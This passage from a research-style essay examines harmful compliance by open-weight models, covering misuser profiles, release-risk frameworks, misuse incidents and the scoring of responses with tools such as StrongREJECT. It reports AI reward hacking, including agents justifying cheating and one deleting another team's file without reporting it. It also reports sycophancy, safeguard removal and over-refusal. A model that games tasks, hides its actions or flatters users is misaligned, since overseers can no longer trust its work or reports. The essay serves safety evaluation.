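Capability is unlikely to explain all of it. An agent that deletes another team's file without reporting it was able to report it. Claude's rate also fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but the newer version may have been better trained against cheating as well as more capable. Testing each model on tasks it can solve honestly about half the time would make the comparison fairer.

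The cheating rate also depends on the test environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

The chains of thought suggest a possible link between cheating and complying with harmful requests. In 72% of cheating episodes, the model explicitly justified its actions, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. The s1.1 models similarly invented innocent purposes for harmful requests. Both habits might come from training that rewards finishing the task, though nobody has shown that they share a mechanism.

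### Sycophancy

A user who asks for confirmation of a false belief needs a correction rather than a refusal, so we can learn little about sycophancy from refusals either. Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech, measures whether models reinforce delusional thinking. The Decoder reported that among models from mid-2025, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, where higher is better.

R1's low score fits the idea that non-refusing models are also sycophantic, but Claude 4 Sonnet's score fits it poorly. Anthropic marketed Claude 4 Sonnet as safety-focused, yet it scored below ChatGPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery.

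In more recent tests, sycophancy rates varied widely between models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 26 models and found an average rate of 9.4%, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Eleven models scored below 5% and six above 15%, with a maximum of 25.5%. The published summary doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

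Gray Swan gives the closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%, close to its reward hacking rate of 18.6%. The similarity means little, because the tests measure different things and one model can't show whether the two traits are correlated. Finding out would require sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful compliance scores for the same set of open and closed models, plus some measure of their capability.

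## How does compliance without a jailbreak change who can do harm?

A model that complies when simply asked is most useful to people who couldn't get past a refusal themselves. It changes little for skilled attackers, who can remove an open model's refusals. Publishing the weights helps both groups, because the developer can no longer see what they are doing or cut off their access.

A compliant model doesn't supply materials, accomplices or patience, so many people who get harmful help still can't act on it.

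### What a misuser needs

Suppose someone with no special AI skills wants help breaking into a company's network. The table shows what this person would need to get it from each of three equally capable models.

| | Closed model with safety training | Open model that refuses | Open model that doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Enough to get past refusals and filters | Enough to find and run a modified copy | Enough to ask, and to run the model if it isn't hosted |
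| Money | A subscription or usage fees | Usage fees, rented computers or own hardware | The same |
| Hardware | None | None if hosted, otherwise from a good home computer to a cluster | The same |
| Exposure to detection | The provider can see every request | Only a host, if there is one, can see requests | The same |
| After discovery | The provider can ban the user and fix the weakness | A downloaded copy keeps working | The same |

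The two open models differ only in skill, and often not by much. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (September 2026), a programmer who blogs as jyn described asking GLM-5.3-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, how to build a pipe bomb. Z.ai's hosted copy refused, but within about a week of the model's release, another group had published a modified copy that, by the group's account, refused nothing on HarmBench.

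Having to look for a modified copy may still deter someone acting on impulse, and modified copies can reason less well than the original. Someone who wants to misuse a model that never refused doesn't have to find a modified copy or risk weaker reasoning.

The closed model is harder to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the full-sized GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have also found Z.ai's safeguards weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks set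 by the nonprofit SaferAI.

Cost rarely determines who can use a model to do harm. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of attempting a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than the others, but most people could afford even $85.

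Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants privacy. A computer that can run GLM-5.3-flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, by jyn's estimate. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 takes 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. A misuser can rent machines instead, but then a cloud company has a record of who paid.

### What disappears when the weights are public

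A closed provider can watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, and withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

The developer of an open model can still publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Companies that build products on the model may be slow to switch, and anyone who wants to misuse it has good reason to keep the old copy.

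The controls on closed models are imperfect too. Tse and colleagues note that some providers sell fine-tuning for closed models, and that this can override the models' safeguards. A banned user may also return under another name. But the provider of a closed model has a chance of noticing misuse, so anyone misusing the model keeps risking detection.

Hosted copies of open models restore some of this control. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so for nearly two weeks it could monitor every user. Once the weights are out, other companies can host the model, and someone who wants to misuse it can choose the host that checks least. Tse and colleagues consider hosting and download sites the main places left for identity checks and monitoring. They also warn that usage restrictions often disappear when someone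 uploads a modified version of a model.

The largest models are expensive to run, so a misuser with little money can usually use the strongest open models only through a host, which may keep records. For complete privacy, they would have to settle for a smaller model that they can run themselves.

### Judging the risk of a release

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for deciding when releasing a model's weights is too dangerous. Tse and colleagues base the decision on four dimensions:

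- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including any regulation and oversight. It varies much more for an open model, which anyone can put to work in a hospital, a bank or a private project.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a malicious user, a flaw in the model or an operator's mistake.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
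- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

A release is too risky when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or become acceptable once defences improve. The framework has no formula for combining the dimensions, so two evaluators could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the release is too risky.

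The judgement puts each model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model in full, provided that even modified versions would pose little risk. They should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and hold back a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, society has to rely on other defences.

In this framework, refusals do little to lower a model's enabling capability, because evaluators assume that someone will try to remove them. Refusals have more effect on the threat source, because they affect how many people can use the capability. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four tiers. The last column of the table below follows from their descriptions of each tier.

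| Actor | Means | What a non-refusing model saves them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | Finding a jailbreak or a modified copy |
| Skilled developers | One powerful machine and public tools for fine-tuning or editing models | Removing the refusals |
| Professional teams | The engineering skill to retrain a model fully and build agents with it | Very little |
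| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Almost nothing |

These tiers aren't separate, because a skilled group can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The two modified models in the CTC Sentinel tests were available this way. A developer therefore can't rely on refusals to keep a dangerous ability from ordinary users unless even experts would find the refusals hard to remove.

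The framework presents Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, but Z.ai benefits from the practice it is judging. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and Z.ai published the weights last. Anthropic's researchers say that GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a staged release controls who gets the model first but doesn't limit what it will do once everyone has it.

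### Six ways in which misusers differ

A single scale from ordinary users to well-resourced actors misses some important combinations, such as a trained biologist who knows little about AI or a wealthy gang that knows nothing about biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a potential misuser by six attributes. Operational infrastructure has four tiers, and the other attributes have five each.

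| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful domain | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
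| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

Zhang based the financial tiers on what real attacks cost. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, the upper limit of the second tier. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which falls in the third tier, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

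These budgets give a rough idea of who could run an open model privately. The upper end of the second tier would cover jyn's home computer, but not the hardware for Kimi K3. Holding that model in memory would take about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. At Zhang's price of roughly $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $720,000. This rough estimate suggests that most of the plotters in the study would have had to rent machines, pay a host or use a smaller model.

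Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who acts alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and spends months preparing. The other is a five-person criminal group that has up to $1 million and is good at building software around AI models, but knows little about its targets and wants to finish within a week. The student already has the expertise and would mainly benefit from help with planning. The group would benefit more from help filling the gaps in its knowledge.

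Non-refusal would affect these two differently. The group falls just short of the tier that can edit a model's weights, but it doesn't need that skill if it can download a copy someone else has edited. The taxonomy measures what people can do alone, so an evaluator also has to consider what others have already published.

The student's case is less clear. Zhang describes someone with little experience beyond consumer AI services, but assigns the student to the tier for people who can run their own models. This matters for detection because only someone who can run a model privately can avoid leaving records with a provider.

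Developers' safety policies are often vague about potential attackers. Zhang examined the policies of 12 companies and found that some describe an attacker's education, budget and time in detail, while others just use labels such as "well-resourced". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

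### The marginal-risk argument

Even a capable, non-refusing model adds little danger if people could already get the same help from other sources. This is the main argument for releasing such models, and it is somewhat persuasive. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is too late to confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

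Releasing an open-weight model can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A full account of marginal risk should subtract benefits like this one, which exist partly because the model refused less.

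The argument depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions with either several leading AI models or internet search alone. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. A capable model may therefore add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, at least for tasks that depend on knowledge.

A model release may seem to add almost nothing to what other models already offer. OpenAI found in 2025 that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other leading open models did about as well. A developer can therefore conclude from the same results that a release is harmless if the baseline is other models, or harmful if the baseline is internet search.

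A closed model is a poor baseline unless evaluators take its safeguards into account. An open-weight model and a closed one may have equal knowledge of chemistry, but a person can't use the closed model's knowledge if it refuses to help or its provider bans their account. The fairest comparison is with the help that a particular kind of misuser could get without the new release. That is one reason to specify the misuser first, as Zhang proposes.

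Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises the chance of a serious attack by 5% over the one before, the total increase is about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single release looks alarming. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for this general concern and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Developers could see the trend by comparing every release with a fixed point in the past as well as with its latest rivals.

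If people can already download an equally capable model with its refusals removed, another non-refusing model does little to change who can do harm. Its compliance matters more if it is much more capable than any other open model, at least until someone publishes a comparable model with its refusals removed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability is available only under a provider's controls. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

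The lag depends on the date as well as the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index. The lag may have shrunk, since AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. But the tests differ, and closed models improved unusually quickly in April 2026.

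Defenders can prepare while a dangerous capability is available only in restricted models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than six months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind.

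The short lag between closed and open models matters when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, because an open model with few safeguards will probably have it within months. If neither the best closed models nor the best open ones can help with a particular attack, it makes no difference whether they are three months apart or a year.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

Most of the public evidence about dangerous uses of open models comes from researchers who were testing them. For example, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

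That is strong evidence of ability, but nobody was harmed. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the weakness is only one step, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. AISI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders.

Well-documented incidents mostly involve closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Claude, which did almost all the work by itself. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Booz Allen also mentions suspected Chinese attacks on several government organisations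 in an Asian country in August 2026, but its summary doesn't name the model.

At least one real attack used an open model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug, which asked a Qwen model to write commands for collecting information from infected government computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Almost any model would write such ordinary commands, so better refusals probably wouldn't have helped. The malware used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could cut off the malware's access.

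Real incidents can be hard to tell from demonstrations. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, despite predictions of disaster. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and new reports of hacking, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. Lambert is not a cybersecurity expert and did not survey incidents systematically.

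The lack of visible disaster is reasonable evidence against the most extreme predictions, since people would notice crippled infrastructure whichever model the attackers had used. It is much weaker evidence against smaller harms, because an increase in fraud or in the number of competent hackers could easily go unnoticed or have other causes.

The record is also biased towards closed models, because their providers can search their logs and publish what they find. Anthropic can report that someone misused Claude, but Z.ai has no logs of what people ask a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. We therefore can't use the number of reported incidents to judge which kind of model people misuse more often. Investigators may find traces of an open model in malware or on a seized computer, but if someone only asks a local model for advice, there may be no evidence linking the model to a later crime.

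## How should a response to a harmful request be scored?

A good score measures how much usable help a response contains, because a model can help after seeming to refuse, or agree and then offer nothing useful. Evaluators also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Even the best automatic scorers make mistakes, and these mistakes matter most for models that rarely give harmful help.

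### Four ways to score one response

Suppose a model must not explain how to make a paper aeroplane, and a user asks it to. The table shows how four scoring methods would probably treat four possible replies.

| Reply | Refusal phrases | Yes-or-no judge | Three labels | Graded usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't recommend this", followed by correct instructions for every fold | Refusal | Harmful | Unsafe compliance | High |
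| "Sure, here's how! Fold the paper carefully until it flies." | Compliance | Often harmful | Unsafe compliance | Low |
| An explanation of why wings produce lift, and a suggestion to fly a kite | Compliance | Depends on the instructions | Safe compliance | Zero |
| "Soak the sheet for ten minutes, roll it into a ball and throw it." | Compliance | Harmful | Unsafe compliance | Often too high |

The crudest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as compliance. Here it misclassifies every reply, because the only one it treats as a refusal is the one with working instructions. Some phrase lists also contain words that appear in the requests themselves. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the refusal word "illegal" in 15.33% of their harmful prompts, so a model that repeats the request before helping can be scored as having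 refused.

Phrase matching works better for finding refusals of harmless requests. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) compared it with GPT-4's judgements and found discrepancies of only 2.4% for a GPT-3.5 model and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B.

A yes-or-no judge is a model that decides whether a response is harmful. It can mark a response as harmful even if it includes a warning, but it can't record partial help, and an eager tone can mislead it. Yang and colleagues explicitly instructed their judge, GPT-4o, to treat an empty "Sure" as safe, but it still gave such replies an average score of 0.961, where 1 means unsafe.

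With three labels, a judge can separate refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A model that suggests a kite then gets credit for a safe answer without being counted as refusing. But the unsafe compliance label still covers full instructions, vague encouragement and nonsense, and some responses are too garbled to fit any label. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, monitored response quality separately so that they wouldn't mistake a damaged model for one that had become better at refusing.

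Graded scoring measures how much the content would help the user carry out the request. Yang and colleagues count content as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, and a restatement of the request doesn't count as useful. They apply this test to each part of a response, because someone who wants the instructions can ignore the warnings around them.

Incompetent help is still hard to grade because the judge has to know that the instructions won't work, for example that a soaked ball of paper won't fly. Checking a chemical recipe may take an expert or a laboratory.

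### How StrongREJECT works

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built StrongREJECT from 313 harmful prompts in six categories and a set of instructions for a judge model. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, but a high score therefore doesn't show that a model can supply rare expertise.

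The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* is the rating for specificity and *c* is the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1.

In the paper aeroplane example, the warning followed by full instructions might get 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, for a score of 7/8, or 0.875. The warning barely affects the score, because the judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers. The vague reply might get 2 for both, for a score of 0.25. The kite suggestion scores 0, because a response with no specific help counts as a refusal.

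The answer about the soaked ball of paper might get 5 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, which gives 0.625. Researchers often count anything above 0.5 as harmful, so this useless answer would count. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure.

StrongREJECT's refusal rating is a poor measure of refusal by itself because it counts unhelpful responses as refusals. A weak model that tries to help and fails would therefore seem to refuse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the full StrongREJECT instructions but calculates its refusal rate from that rating alone.

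To check their method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses to jailbreak prompts, and took the median rating for each. They then compared several automatic scorers with these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scorer | Average overestimate of harm | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| Yes-or-no question about refusal | 0.354 | 0.407 |
| HarmBench yes-or-no classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 |
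| StrongREJECT instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 |

The HarmBench classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT despite giving only yes-or-no answers, so checking responses for harmful content instead of refusal seems to matter more than using a finer scale. The finer scale helped more with responses that people considered at least partly harmful, where the average errors were 0.239 for HarmBench and 0.196 for StrongREJECT.

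Yang and colleagues set a harder test, in which a scorer had to rank four harmful responses to each prompt above refusals, warnings, irrelevant answers and empty promises. StrongREJECT's instructions did best among the four existing sets of judge instructions, with 0.750 out of 1, while phrase matching scored close to zero. Counting the words a response shared with a sample harmful answer did better, at 0.823. An empty promise shares few words with a full set of instructions, which helps explain this result. But evaluators would need a sample harmful answer for every prompt, and the word count could miss a harmful response that described a different method.

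### Measuring both kinds of error

A scorer labels one response at a time. To describe a model, evaluators need two rates from two sets of prompts:

- Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe response | harmful prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The two rates have no fixed sum because they describe different prompts. A model can also answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing, so its harmful compliance rate can be lower than 100% minus its refusal rate on harmful prompts. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, answers 30 safely and gives harmful help with 10, its harmful compliance rate is 10%, not 40%.

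XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless and harmful prompts. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a program), and 200 harmful ones. Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy for newer models, since even Llama 3 70B answers nearly all the harmless prompts properly.

OR-Bench was built to be larger and harder. A lightly safeguarded model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five prompts that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on which ones were safe. This produced about 80,000 harmless prompts, including around 1,000 especially hard ones, and a separate set of about 600 harmful ones.

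The developers estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass this vote are actually harmful, so very low over-refusal rates are hard to compare. A model that refuses 0.8% of the prompts may be refusing only harmful ones, so it isn't clearly worse than a model that refuses 0.3%.

### An audit of 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models. They used XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (about 251,000 hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups) and BOLD (7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia). Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, gave each of the more than 7.1 million responses one of the three labels.

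The table shows the OR-Bench results as scored by the Llama judge, in order of over-refusal. It leaves out the Llama judge's own responses, which the audit includes.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Bllossom-8B | 7.96% | 0.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
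| Rakuten-7B | 7.58% | 2.34% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5.63% | 13.46% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 8.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Jais-7B | 3.07% | 14.86% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Silma-9B | 2.51% | 15.35% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
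| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

Airavata, an Indian model, has the seventh-highest harmful compliance rate, yet it would rank far ahead of the others if evaluators judged safety by refusals. It refuses two-fifths of the harmless prompts and helps with more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so its refusals seem to have little to do with whether a prompt is harmful.

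The same ranking would put DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small distilled R1 model, next to Qwen-2.5-32B near the bottom. Both answer almost every harmless prompt, but DeepSeek-R1-7B gives harmful responses to 29.71% of the harmful prompts and Qwen-2.5-32B to none. Qwen-2.5-7B also does well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, so even a small model can avoid harmful compliance without refusing many harmless requests.

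Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032 between models' over-refusal and harmful compliance rates, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect trade-off. They conclude that the first rate gives essentially no information about the second. But that result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the table is about −0.40, which suggests a moderate trade-off, although 20 models are too few to rule out chance.

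Cui and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off in 32 open and closed models. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Using ranks reduces the influence of extreme cases such as Airavata, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since the rank correlation for the audit's models is only about 0.31. Cui and colleagues also used the hard prompts, which they had selected because several leading models refused them. They counted refusals of harmful prompts instead of unsafe responses, so models got no credit for answering a harmful request safely.

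Even a strong trade-off wouldn't make one rate a substitute for the other, given exceptions such as Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate was only 0.22% on ToxiGen, whose prompts contain hateful statements rather than requests for dangerous instructions. Teuken's over-refusal rate rose from 4.62% on OR-Bench to 32.28% on ToxiGen. The audit's XSTest compliance figure for DeepSeek-R1-7B is 12.44%, but this appears to be a share of all 450 prompts. As a share of the 200 harmful prompts, it would be 28%, close to the OR-Bench result.

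Two of the audit's broader conclusions are less well supported. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that behaviour is stable within model families, but the over-refusal rate on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 17.08% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also argue that models protect people with disabilities less well than other groups. Their most striking example is Airavata, which gave harmful responses to 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability, but DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate was lower for that group than for any of the other twelve.

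All these models are old by late 2026, and most have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only the two DeepSeek models write a chain of thought. The audit is therefore a poor guide to how current open models rank, though it is still good evidence that refusal counts can mislead.

### How far judges agree

Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but whose harmful compliance rates had a correlation of 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. The judges disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or safety warnings.

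One of the researchers then checked 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had reportedly disagreed. The human labels matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41, which is impossible because a label can't match both judges when they disagree. The audit also contradicts the reported disagreements by giving the judges perfect agreement on XSTest. Given these inconsistencies, the check is not good evidence that either judge is reliable.

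*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) also found more agreement about refusals. Three extra judges agreed with the main one on 94.3 to 95.0% of responses to harmless prompts, but only 84.8 to 91.2% of responses to harmful ones. The tested method's overall compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% across judges, so judges can disagree about individual responses and still produce similar overall rates.

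Human raters don't fully agree either. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), they agreed on 89.0% of decisions about whether a response gave meaningful harmful help. Their kappa was 0.80, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Four judge models had kappas from 0.74 to 0.94 against the raters' consensus. The main judge's five mistakes were all safe responses it labelled harmful, while the strictest of the other judges missed ten responses that the raters considered harmful.

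Agreement drops on borderline cases. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many that automatic judges had disagreed on. They rated only 132 of the 240 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Even on those, GPT-4o matched the human label just 78% of the time.

The most worrying result is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where people checked 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5 and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Their instructions counted an unworkable plan as harmful if the model had tried to comply, so they weren't marking responses down for being wrong. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. Changing their thresholds didn't help, and judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

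These figures don't mean that StrongREJECT is wrong 78% of the time, because the researchers left out the responses it had called safe, most of which were probably safe. Many of the responses they kept came from attacks that generate thousands of attempts. When harmful responses are rare, most of the responses that a fairly accurate judge flags can still be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the judge catches them all, but also wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It will flag 397 responses, of which only about a quarter are harmful.

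In the same example, a true harmful compliance rate of 1% would look like 4%. The same error would matter far less for a model that complies 60% of the time. Judges can therefore identify a plainly non-refusing model, but the small differences between the safest models may be mostly judge error.

A vote among several judges can help with ordinary responses. People agreed with 88% of the "compliant" labels from the panel used by In and colleagues, and the panel caught 92% of all compliant responses. But a vote can't correct mistakes the judges share, so people still need to check a sample, especially of responses labelled harmful.

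### How the threshold moves the headline rate

Even with perfect ratings, evaluators have to decide how much help counts as harmful. On five-point scales, Yong and Bach counted any score above 1, *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts 3 or more, and Fu and colleagues counted only 5. Suppose ten responses score 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The harmful compliance rate is 70% by Yong and Bach's rule, 50% with a threshold of 3, and 20% by Fu and colleagues' rule. The three scales are also worded differently, so published rates aren't comparable even after adjusting the threshold.

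With StrongREJECT's usual threshold of 0.5, a response counts as harmful only if its ratings for specificity and convincingness add up to more than 6. A response rated 3 on both falls just short, but one more point on either would classify it as harmful. A judge that gives slightly higher ratings could therefore raise the reported rate of harmful responses considerably.

Some researchers avoid a threshold by reporting the average score, but an average of 0.5 could mean that every response was half useful, or that half were useless and half were complete. The number of responses at each score is more informative.

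The choice of scorer affects results even for direct requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 direct requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Its harmful compliance rate was 30% when scored by refusal phrases, 4% when scored by a trained classifier, and 24% when scored by a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria with a threshold of 0.5.

The number of attempts matters as well. In *Mood Matters* (2026), a model fails on a prompt if any of ten responses is both compliant and harmful. If each response has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in *K* attempts is

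1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful response on each attempt, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one harmful response. Testing for any harmful response across several attempts is fair for a model that people can run as often as they like, but the result isn't comparable with a rate based on single responses.

Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had a harmful compliance rate of 0% on the 50 plain requests with all three scorers. When they sampled 100 responses to each request without changing the wording, the rate rose to 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% when scored by the StrongREJECT criteria.

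Some of that rise may reflect scoring errors, since the responses included incoherent and unrelated text. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and each request gets 100 responses, about 63% of requests will have at least one flagged response, even for a model that never helps. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

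### Should the chain of thought count?

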